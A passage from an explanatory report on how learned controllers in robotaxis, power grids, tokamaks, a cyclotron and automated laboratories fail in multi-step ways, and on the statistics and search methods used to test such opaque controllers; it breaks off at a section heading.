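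The extra work then spread to other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. They were already handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual. One stationary vehicle held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, notes that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. The city cautions that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the power cut.

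Some vehicles also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular vehicles first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each vehicle as independent. This blocking is the closest either case comes to a conflict between controllers.

Waymo has not said what triggered the vehicles' confirmation requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether that step depended on a learned component. Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the disruption an "operational management failure".

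The overload was easier to foresee than the Cruise sequence. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That ratio can work when requests for help arrive at different times, but a power cut causes hundreds of requests at once. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

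Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that vehicles in a marked region need not contact remote assistance when traffic lights are out. These changes address power cuts, but other events can also affect many vehicles at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service again in November 2026 after several vehicles could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

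### How load moves through a power grid

When Waymo's assistants fell behind, hotline staff, dispatchers and fire crews had more to do. Similarly, when a power line fails, other lines have to carry more electricity, and engineers can calculate where it will go. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that each transmission line has a thermal limit, beyond which it can overheat and sag dangerously close to the ground. Automatic protection or an operator may then disconnect the line to prevent permanent damage. Its power shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn.

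Disconnecting a power line protects it but shifts its load to other lines, which makes another disconnection more likely. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, and share a load of 180 equally, so each carries 60. If one trips, the other two carry 90 each and the grid survives. If the total were 210, each line would carry 70, still well below its limit, and the grid would look about as healthy as the first. But if one line tripped, the other two would carry 105 each, and when one of those tripped, the last would have to carry all 210.

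Learned controllers might help to stop such cascades. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, trained agents in simulation to set the output of every generator on a grid hit by up to three successive shocks, such as an earthquake and its aftershocks. In their example, losing one line overloads and trips two others, and an aftershock then breaks another line and starts a new cascade. They used two standard test grids, one with 14 connection points, 5 generators and 20 lines, and the other with 118 connection points, 54 generators and 179 lines. Each agent trained for 300 episodes and then ran for 1,000 more, with the win rate defined as the share of episodes that met the simulation's criteria for success.

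| Control method | Win rate, 14-point grid | Win rate, 118-point grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| All generators at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| All generators at full power | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

The agent did best on both grids, but on the larger one a fixed rule of half power came within 0.8 percentage points of the agent's win rate. Chance could easily produce that difference of eight wins in a thousand. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the agent's actions were similar, because the states it observed differed little. The agent may therefore have learned a good fixed setting for each grid more than a way of responding to cascades. The win rate also doesn't show what the lost episodes had in common, which an operator would need to know to prevent them.

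### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare combination by multiplying the chances of its parts. Suppose that a machine suffers serious damage only when three faults occur in the same run: a sensor misreads, an actuator reaches its limit and an interlock fails. Each happens in 1 run in 100. If they are independent, the chance of all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one run in a million.

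Now suppose that one sensor fault in ten brings the other two with it, perhaps because all three devices share a power supply. The chance becomes about

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one run in a thousand.

The estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand. Even if the other faults accompanied only one sensor fault in a hundred, the true rate would be a hundred times the estimate. In a common-cause failure, one event directly produces several faults, as when the power cut darkened many traffic lights at once. In a cascade, each fault causes the next. Multiplication fails in both cases because it uses the ordinary probability of each fault instead of its probability given the faults that have already occurred.

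Separate records for each component would not reveal the error, because each fault could still occur in exactly 1 run in 100. The error would show only in how often the faults occur together, which an operator would see on average about once in a thousand runs. A closed loop makes dependence between faults likely, since the controller's response to one fault determines the conditions in which every other component operates next.

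### Listing the paths in advance

An event tree is a diagram of what could follow from a single starting event. The tree splits in two wherever a safeguard might work or fail, and each path ends in an outcome. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path, provided that each is conditional on everything before it.

For the Cruise taxi, the tree could start with a collision with a pedestrian. The first split would be whether the software locates the impact correctly, and the second whether the map shows that the taxi is already in the outermost lane. If each of these failed 1 time in 20 (an invented rate), the taxi would pull over wrongly after 1 in 400 such collisions. But if the pedestrian is lying too low for the lidar, the first failure might happen half the time, and the taxi would pull over wrongly after 1 in 40. The tree can represent this only if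 someone adds a split for the pedestrian's position.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe commands instead of failed parts. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, including people, showing who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. For every command, they ask four questions about how it could be unsafe, and finally they work out what could cause each unsafe command. For the command to pull over after a collision, the four questions might produce these entries:

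| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The taxi stays in the path of an ambulance. |
| Given when it should not be | The taxi pulls over with a person underneath. |
| Given at the wrong time | It moves before remote staff have looked at the scene. |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | It keeps going although something is resisting the wheels. |

Analysts using the method could have identified the danger in the Cruise case without anticipating the Nissan or the map error, and even though no component had broken. They can also include the remote assistants as controllers who may answer too late. But the method does not estimate how likely such events are, and its results depend on whether the analysts drew the right connections between the parts.

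Both methods become less informative when the controller is opaque. An event tree needs a probability for each split, including the probability that the controller responds well after an earlier fault has altered the plant. The controller's success rate in ordinary operation is the wrong number to use here. It may also be unclear where to put the splits. The DIII-D controller issues a new set of commands 4,000 times a second, and the harm may come from a gradual drift in which no single command is clearly a failure.

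STPA gets further, because its four questions do not depend on how the controller works. Asking them about each of the 18 coil commands at DIII-D gives 72 entries to examine. Analysts then have trouble identifying what could cause an unsafe command. The Cruise software recorded a side impact that they could trace back to the lidar, but the DIII-D network produces no such intermediate result. An analyst can write "the network responds wrongly to the plasma", but an operator cannot learn from that entry which plasmas to avoid.

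Analysts can still impose a rule that applies whatever the network computes, such as one that forbids a vehicle to move after a collision until a person has checked the scene. They then have to analyse the rule, including how many vehicles might need that person at the same time.

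## What have experiments run by learned controllers shown so far?

Learned controllers have run real plasmas and particle beams for periods ranging from a fraction of a second to a whole night. The teams reported no damage to their machines, but several recorded events that could have been the first steps of a multi-step failure. In one case a plasma expanded towards the wall, in another a false reading led to a wrong command, and in a third beam losses rose slowly overnight. These episodes are direct evidence on whether operators could have predicted where trouble would start.

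### Plasma shape at DIII-D

In the best-known early result, Degrave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to control the coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, directly from raw magnetic readings. In 2024, Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning at DIII-D to avoid tearing instabilities, which break up the nested magnetic surfaces that hold heat in the plasma.

Subbotin and colleagues then replaced DIII-D's usual shape control with the small network described earlier. They trained two controllers for a first test session (RL24) and two for a later one (RL25).

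The simulated plasmas used to train the RL24 controllers had no outside heating and cooled during each run, so even the hot ones did not stay hot. A run lasted at most one second. The training also gave little weight to later consequences, because a reward counted for 10 percent less with each millisecond of delay. A consequence 30 milliseconds away, about the length of the chain of events on NSTX, counted for 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent, of an immediate one. A policy trained this way can still avoid a slow failure if the states leading to it already receive a low reward. But the training gives little reward for accepting a worse plasma shape now to prevent a disruption later.

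The team could hand a plasma over to the network mid-shot, which let them test it at the end of other experiments. After a half-second trial, they ran one RL24 controller for three seconds in shot 201382, with more heating than in its training reference shot. The controller kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues say the plasma took up more space because its pressure was higher and the controller produced 15 percent less total current in the shaping coils.

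This looks like the start of a multi-step failure. The plasma stayed hot, unlike the plasmas in training, and the controller's response added to the expansion. The sequence stopped because the boundary settled in its new position, much as the scalar plant with a constant error in its commands settled at 0.014. An alarm based only on the position of the plasma's centre would not have gone off.

The other RL24 controller had a reference shot with poor confinement and only short bursts of beam heating at 2 megawatts, but it held the shape of a high-confinement plasma under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts. The deviations were larger than usual and disappeared once the beams were off. For both RL24 controllers, the errors in shape stayed below 2 centimetres at low pressure and grew as the pressure rose. Operators choose the heating power, so after a few such shots they could have roughly forecast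 the size of the errors in the next one.

The team changed the simulated plasmas used to train the RL25 controllers. The simulator took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant through each run. These controllers kept the overall shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. Changes in heating and injections of frozen fuel pellets had no visible effect on the position of the centre, and the errors no longer grew with pressure. The constant profiles may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the RL25 controllers also had more varied starting states (2,230 from 14 shots, compared with 119 from 5 shots for the controller in shot 201382).

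The remaining error was in the vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. It was typically off by about 4 centimetres vertically but only 0.4 centimetres horizontally. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control. The weakness with heating also corresponded to something the training had left out.

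The error statistics for the RL25 controllers come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 shots, a window the team chose to exclude transients. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a multi-step failure would probably begin during a transient. Each controller works with only one arrangement of the coil wiring, which operators sometimes change between shots. A mismatch between controller and wiring is easy to foresee, and a simple check before the shot would prevent it.

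### Other tokamaks, on the machine and in simulation

Later in 2026, Sonker, Hu and colleagues tested a different approach at DIII-D (*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*). They trained 25 neural networks on about 16,000 past shots to predict plasma behaviour, then trained a policy using those networks as simulators. The policy adjusts particle beams, microwave heating and gas to control the plasma's rotation speed or electron temperature.

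The team ran the controller on the real machine in two shots. In the rotation shot, the sensors recorded a large spike soon after the controller took over, which the team attributes mostly to measurement error. The controller responded by reducing one of the beams to slow the plasma down, but slowed it too much. It recovered within the same shot by raising the microwave heating to bring the rotation back up. In the other shot, the electrons were on average about 6.5 million degrees hotter than their target of roughly 16 million. Their temperature was already rising sharply when the controller took over.

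Sonker and colleagues present these shots as demonstrations, not statistical evidence. They add that sensors and actuators often drop out in real operation, and that their training did not include such faults. The shots therefore do not show how the policy would respond if a beam stopped working.

In their simulated tests, the ranking of controllers depended partly on the simulator. On the rotation task, a policy that used only the current reading came last of five in one learned simulator and second in the other. Their own policy, which also receives a learned summary of recent history, came first in both. The type of reading used in training made a larger difference. Physicists reconstruct smooth plasma profiles after a shot, but a controller has to work with noisier real-time readings. When the simulator supplied these noisier readings, a policy trained on smooth profiles scored −1,032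 on rotation and one trained on simulated real-time readings scored −405, on a scale where zero is perfect.

On EXL-50U, a compact tokamak in China, the main danger is that the plasma runs away vertically. In one recent series of 251 shots, 38 percent ended in disruptions, and vertical runaway caused 77 percent of those. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a learned controller to regulate the plasma's vertical position in more than ten real shots. In seven of those shots, they compared it with the conventional controller over neighbouring 100-millisecond periods. Both controllers typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the learned controller used less coil voltage in all seven comparisons.

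The plasma current was nearly steady during all of those periods. In shot 20177, the team kept the learned controller running for another 100 milliseconds while the current was ramping down. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training. The ramp-down is scheduled, so operators could know beforehand when this mismatch would begin, even if they could not calculate how the plasma would move.

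Learned control of the ramp-up at the start of a shot has so far been tested only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* describes a policy for EAST, another Chinese tokamak, that has to bring a growing plasma clear of the inner wall. In 1,024 simulated scenarios, the policy managed this in 86 percent and kept the plasma clear to the end in 58 percent. Failures were concentrated at high current. Between 300 and 350 kiloamperes, only 28 percent of runs stayed clear to the end, compared with 73 to 74 percent at lower currents. A simple rule based on the target current and the plasma's width predicted well which runs would get clear of the wall. The developers suspect that many of the failed targets are physically unattainable without extra heating, in which case the rule describes the machine's limits as much as the policy's.

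### The PSI cyclotron

In a cyclotron, protons spiral outwards and gain energy on each turn from electric fields in devices called resonators. With fewer resonators working, the protons need more turns, and neighbouring turns lie closer together at the exit, where a stray beam can hit equipment. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 days of testing a learned controller on a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute. Every ten seconds, the controller received 14 readings, including the beam's timing at eight points and the losses near the exit, and adjusted 14 settings.

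The team increased the risk in stages:

1. Operators set up each configuration by hand at the full beam current of 2 milliamperes. Manual scans had already established how far the two most powerful settings could move without setting off an interlock.
2. The policy trained on the real machine at 20 microamperes, 1 percent of that current, so that a lost beam would carry little power.
3. In three of the five configurations, the trained policy then ran overnight without further learning.
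4. At the end of the campaign, the team raised the current step by step to 800 microamperes.

They also added software interlocks to the machine's existing protection. The first tripped if a timing signal became invalid, losses passed a threshold, or the extracted current moved more than 20 percent from its nominal value. The software then restored the last working settings, with a small random change so that it would not keep running into the same problem. If the beam did not recover in time, a second interlock took control away from the policy and kept the machine in a safe mode until the current had been steady for at least 40 seconds. Restoring old settings relies on them still producing a good beam, which is less certain if the machine has drifted since or if its magnets respond differently because of their recent history.

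The number of interlocks during training varied widely:

| Turns | Working resonators | How training began | Steps to convergence | Interlocks | Of these, after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | From scratch | 535 | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on a surrogate model | 291 | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | 3 | With the policy from 73 turns | 1,117 | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | 2 | From scratch | 114 | 0 | 0 |
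| 60 | 4 | From scratch | 217 | 4 | 1 |

Convergence here means that every later attempt reached the target within ten steps. (The paper's own summary table lists the 89-turn run as pretrained, but its text and conclusion indicate that this run started from scratch.)

Much of the variation came from how long training took. Before convergence, the policy tripped 3.4 interlocks per hundred steps at 72 turns, 4.1 at 73 and 4.3 at 74. Pretraining at 73 turns seems to have reduced the total number of trips by shortening the learning period, since each step was about as likely to trip an interlock as at 72 turns.

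Training at 89 turns caused no interlocks in 114 steps, which would have been hard to predict. With only two resonators, this configuration was the most sensitive to small errors, and operators had set off seven interlocks while setting it up by hand. At the 72-turn rate, 114 steps would have produced about four interlocks. The seemingly minor change of moving a trained policy from 73 turns to 74 led to the slowest training and the most interlocks. Haj Tahar and colleagues point to the smaller spacing between turns near the exit.

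### Why an accurate surrogate helped once and hurt once

The surrogate model used for pretraining was a neural network that predicted the eight timing signals from the machine's settings and conditions. It learned from 27 million records covering more than 63 days of past operation. On records kept out of training, its R² was 0.99, so it accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the signals.

At 73 turns, the policy pretrained on the surrogate learned faster and more smoothly than the one trained from scratch. At 89 turns, the pretrained policy was unstable and slow to improve, while the one trained from scratch converged in under an hour. The team concludes that the surrogate has to match the conditions in which the policy will operate.

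A high R² does not guarantee such a match, because the test records came from the same periods of operation as the training records. The effect of each setting also changes with the number of turns. The team measured a stronger response to the main coil at higher turn numbers, so a correction learned at fewer turns could be too strong at 89 turns. As with the scalar plant, a correction of the wrong size can still shrink an error, but one that is far too strong makes it grow.

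The records included about three months with two resonators of the type used at 89 turns, so a complete lack of data on that hardware cannot be the explanation. Another possible reason is that the surrogate predicted only timing, not beam losses, to which the 89-turn beam was especially sensitive. The team did not test these explanations separately.

### A quiet night and a faulty reset

In the overnight runs at 74, 89 and 60 turns, the team occasionally changed the settings at random to imitate drift. The policy corrected these disturbances and no interlocks tripped. In the 74-turn run, however, beam losses gradually rose. About half an hour of retraining the next day brought them back to nearly zero.

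The policy's definition of success left room for this. An attempt succeeded if its reward was above −0.08. Leaving out a penalty for using the smaller correction coils, the reward was

−½ × [tanh(timing error / 10) + tanh(excess loss / 30)]

With perfect timing, the excess loss could reach 4.8 nanoamperes before the reward fell to the success limit of −0.08. Losses at 74 turns had been below 1 nanoampere after training, so they could have grown about fivefold while every attempt still counted as a success. The machine's warning threshold was much higher, at 30 nanoamperes. The team tightened the limit to −0.06 for the other two nights and losses stayed low, but those nights also used different configurations. A plot of losses over time would have shown such a rise long before any interlock did.

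The last stage tested whether a policy trained at 20 microamperes would work with a stronger beam. At each new current, up to 800 microamperes, a reset routine moved the settings at random, and the policy restored the beam within five steps every time. At 300 microamperes, it cut losses from 95 to 0.3 nanoamperes in three steps.

Haj Tahar and colleagues report that the policy triggered no interlocks in these tests. But above 300 microamperes, the random changes made by the reset routine, which were harmless at low current, sometimes produced an unsafe combination of settings and tripped an interlock before the policy could act. The team then narrowed the range of allowed settings and reduced the size of each change. Someone forecasting failures only from the policy's behaviour would have missed this problem, because the policy still worked.

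The trained policy was not a substitute for the operators' skill, since operators usually changed the number of turns in about ten minutes and the policy took hours to train. The team also says it has not shown recovery from a major equipment failure within the few seconds that a future accelerator-driven reactor would allow.

### Results from other accelerators

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) surveys many more deployments. At AWAKE, a CERN experiment that accelerates electrons in a plasma, trained policies set up the electron beam in a handful of steps, while standard optimisation programs needed up to a few hundred. When researchers tried the same policies weeks or months later, some needed more steps and others failed, because the relation between the settings and the beam had drifted. Operators could have expected some decline, but they could not have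 predicted when it would become serious.

Simulation can also exaggerate a policy's advantage. At ARES, a linear accelerator in Germany, researchers compared a learned policy with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting using a statistical model of earlier results. In simulation, the learned policy's typical final error was about a tenth of that of Bayesian optimisation. The gap was smaller on the real machine, though the policy still did better in most of the 22 trials.

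In one study from the survey, researchers tested how controllers handle a failed component. They simulated the system that keeps the LHC's beam oscillating at the right frequencies, with one of 16 magnets stuck at a random setting. The conventional controller failed in every test, and the best learned controller failed in two thirds of them.

According to Anzalone, existing deployments handle safety by penalising bad outcomes in the reward, restarting after a violation, or restricting the policy's commands. "None provides formal safety guarantees." No explanation of the learned policy has been evaluated in any of them either. Operators of these machines therefore base their confidence on past runs and on the limits placed around the controller.

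### Automated laboratories: errors that last for hours

In a self-driving laboratory, an early error often persists because the software uses the faulty result to choose the next experiment. In a hypothetical example, a reagent loses 2 percent of its strength every hour, and yields fall in proportion. The laboratory tests recipe A with fresh reagent in the evening and measures a yield of 70 percent. Twelve hours later, the reagent has 78 percent of its original strength, so recipe B, which would yield 80 percent with fresh reagent, yields only 63 percent. The software therefore ranks A above B and tests variations of A for the next day. Each measurement is accurate, but repeating A in the morning would reveal the problem because it would yield only 55 percent. A drifting balance or pump can cause the same kind of mistake.

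A recipe can also specify a step that the equipment cannot perform. If a pump cannot deliver less than 1 microlitre and the recipe specifies 0.3, the pump may deliver 1 or nothing. If the software records 0.3 anyway, it learns a false relation between recipe and result, and may request even smaller amounts next time.

*Safe-SDL* describes a real AI-directed synthesis in which a false result affected later steps. One step made both the intended product and an unexpected by-product with the same molecular mass. The laboratory's mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system treated the step as a success and continued, ending with a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the same sequence could have been dangerous if the by-product had been reactive. The laboratory then added nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass. *Safe-SDL* also lists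 incidents in which reactions overheated, robots collided with objects, and systems combined incompatible chemicals after misidentifying one of them.

Many of these laboratories use large language models to plan experiments, so it matters whether the planner can recognise hazards before any robot moves. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 164 laboratory tasks photographed by a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also had to identify hazards and write plans in their own words. For dangerous tasks, the correct plan was to stop, call a person or refuse.

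| | Multiple choice | Overall safety score, open answers | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 32.9% |

Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 32.0 percent between the two formats, while the human score fell by less than 5 points. A laboratory that chose its planner from multiple-choice results would overestimate the planner's safety. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the strongest current models would perform. LABSHIELD grades answers about images, not a robot's actions. A model that missed a hazard in a photograph might still notice it during the work, and a robot might drop a flask while carrying out a safe plan.

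### Safeguards proposed for laboratories

*Safe-SDL* proposes protections that do not depend on the planner being right. One is a fixed procedure for every physical operation, modelled on database transactions. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulation against safety limits, carries out the operation, and confirms the result with sensors. If a check fails, the operation stops.

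A control barrier function is a filter that changes a command only as much as safety requires. For a flask that must stay below 80 °C, the remaining margin at temperature T is h = 80 − T. One possible rule lets the margin shrink by at most a tenth of its current value each second. The flask may then warm by 2 degrees per second at 60 °C, but by only 0.1 degrees per second at 79 °C. If the planner's command would heat the flask faster than this, the filter replaces it with the highest heat setting that satisfies the rule.

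Both protections depend on the measurements they receive. In the earlier example of the leaning vial, a filter against overfilling would calculate the remaining space from the balance's low reading and let the arm keep pouring. A final check with the mass spectrometer would have approved the wrong mixture. An independent sensor would help in both cases, but a stricter limit might not.

The evidence from hardware is partial. *Safe-SDL* reports that UniLabOS, an existing laboratory system, separates the approval of an operation from its execution and uses sensors to confirm the result. The paper also describes a case in which a planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The software rejected the plan because a simulation predicted that the temperature would rise to 300 °C. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepted that plan. This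 example shows the value of simulating first, but it did not test the real-time filter, because the software rejected the first plan before any chemical moved. The paper supports the full combination of protections with an analysis of existing systems, not a hardware trial of the whole design.

### How far to trust the record

These experiments had few runs. A controller with a 25 percent chance of losing the plasma in each shot would still get through 11 shots without a loss about 4 percent of the time. One with a 50 percent chance of failing each night would have a one-in-eight chance of getting through three nights without a failure. The experiments can rule out controllers that fail most of the time, but a dozen shots can't establish a failure rate nearly as low as a power plant or a large accelerator would need.

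The teams also kept the risks low. At PSI, the policy trained at 1 percent of the normal beam current, within limits that operators had scanned beforehand. At EXL-50U, the learned controller controlled the plasma for a few hundred milliseconds at most in the shots described in detail. The results therefore apply to each controller together with its limits and supervisors, and don't show how it would behave with wider limits or without supervision.

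Published results probably look better than typical ones, because a team whose controller lost the plasma in its first shot has less reason to write a paper and may retrain and try again. The choice of measurement period can also make a controller look better. If Xing and colleagues had reported only the steady part of shot 20177, readers would not have learned about the ramp-down.

Even so, in the problems that the teams did report, control usually got worse when the machine entered conditions that the training had covered poorly. Operators could often have named those conditions beforehand: sustained heating, a falling plasma current, or a machine that had drifted for months. But some controllers coped well with unfamiliar conditions. The PSI policy worked at 40 times its training current, and a DIII-D controller trained on a poorly confined plasma held a well-confined one. A list of differences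 between training and use is therefore a sensible guide to where operators should be careful, but it will include many conditions in which nothing goes wrong. It would also have missed the reset routine at PSI, which was not part of the learned controller.

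## How much can operators learn by testing an opaque controller?

In black-box testing, operators can choose the conditions of each run and record the controller's inputs and outputs, but they can't explain its decisions. The simplest method is to run the controller many times and count the failures.

### Counting runs without a failure

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

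(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The approximation is poor for very short series, so the first two rows of this table use the exact equation.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 3 (the number of overnight runs at PSI) | 63% |
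| 11 (the number of shots in the DIII-D error statistics) | 24% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The amount of testing in the last row is not feasible on a tokamak. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on about 18,000 DIII-D shots, which had taken nearly a decade to collect.

Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it, because the relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent number of runs as 10ʳ⁺² for a failure rate of 10⁻ʳ. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of Go2, a four-legged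 robot whose policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test conditions vary in the same way as the conditions of use. If a controller always gives the same command for the same readings, operators learn little more from 300 repeats from one starting point than from a single run. At PSI, 300 runs without a failure at 20 microamperes would not have revealed the fault in the reset routine, which failed above 300 microamperes. The count also restarts from zero if developers retrain the controller.

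### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Most runs of a good controller end without failure, so testers try to provoke failures, usually in a simulator.

In adaptive stress testing, an adversary is trained by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that make the controller fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator computes the new state, and the adversary receives a signal showing whether a failure has occurred. Its reward favours failures caused by probable disturbances, because otherwise it could cause failures with implausible ones, such as a hurricane in a harbour. Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision.

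Because the adversary favors probable disturbances, it tends to choose several moderate ones in a row over a single large one. Suppose that random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 hit the scalar plant at every step. The plant's power supply limits each command to 0.1, so the plant can't recover once its deviation passes 0.5. A single disturbance of 0.5 would take the deviation from zero to that threshold. So would three in a row of 0.23, 0.19 and 0.16, because the supply is too weak to cancel each one before the next arrives. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the three moderate ones are about 860 times as likely as two steps with no disturbance and one with a disturbance of 0.5. A tester who tried only large single disturbances would miss the more probable way for the plant to fail.

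Adaptive stress testing finds a likely path to failure, but it doesn't show how often failures happen. Importance sampling estimates this by making dangerous conditions more common in tests than in ordinary use, then weighting each run to correct for the difference. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the weight as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the run's conditions in ordinary use and q(x) is their probability in the test.

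Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and half of those runs fail. In ordinary testing, 1 run in 2,000 would fail. If testers create the fault in half of their runs, 1 run in 4 fails, and each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 400 runs they would see about 100 failures and estimate a failure rate of 100 × 0.002/400 = 0.0005, the correct rate. Ordinary testing would need about 200,000 runs for similar precision. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the method to whole sets of starting states, and operators could use such results to decide which starting states are safe.

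However, testers have to know in advance which conditions to make more common, and how common they are in reality. If a second fault is just as dangerous but the testers rarely create it, their estimate will probably be too low, and they won't be able to tell from the data. Long sequences are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of a 100-step run can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000, so a few runs may determine the whole estimate.

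Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a program that starts with a set of random runs and repeatedly recombines the most promising ones. A run is promising if it earned little reward, if a classifier rates it as likely to fail, or if the controller rated its chosen actions only slightly above the alternatives. STARLA joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where the controller's ratings of its options were about the same in both runs. It also makes small changes to individual states. After at most ten rounds, it executes the best candidates to check which ones fail.

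On a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in 5,441 runs, while random testing found 1,789. On a second task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, it found 466 in 2,948 runs, compared with 390 for random testing. These gains are modest, and the failures weren't rare, as about a third of random runs on the cart task failed. If the controller departed from a spliced run during the final check, the program replaced the controller's reading with the one from the spliced run, so some of the failures depended on readings slightly different from those the simulator produced. STARLA also uses the controller's internal ratings of its options and part of its training data, which a supplier may not share.

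### A search with 50 runs

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies that fail less often and allowed each method only 50 simulator runs. DreamTest uses the policy's training log to learn how the surroundings change and how the policy tends to act. Given a new starting configuration, such as a layout of parked cars, it predicts several versions of the run and calculates a failure score. A search uses this score to select configurations, and the testers run only those in the simulator.

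The table shows how many new failures the simulator confirmed among the 50 runs, averaged over ten repetitions. The competing methods predict success or failure directly from the configuration, without predicting the steps in between.

| Task | Best search with DreamTest | Best search with a competing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
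| Driving round a track | 12.2 | 6.8 |

On the parking task, the search found 14.5 new failures in 50 runs, nearly 30 times as many as the 0.5 found by random testing. The policy failed in about 1.4 percent of ordinary parking configurations, so the search's 29 percent rate doesn't measure how often the policy normally fails. The search's advantage over the competing predictors was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid.

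The log overstated how often the finished policy failed. In the log, 2.6 percent of parking runs failed, but 1.4 percent did when Xu and colleagues re-ran the configurations after training. DreamTest's predictions were also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Given one configuration that fails and one that succeeds, it ranked the failing one higher about 82 percent of the time on ordinary parking layouts, but 63 percent of the time when the goal was a parking slot missing from the log. Guessing would give 50 percent. A search guided by past data is therefore weakest in conditions the data didn't cover, where the learned controllers at DIII-D and EXL-50U also had trouble.

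### What an unsuccessful search proves

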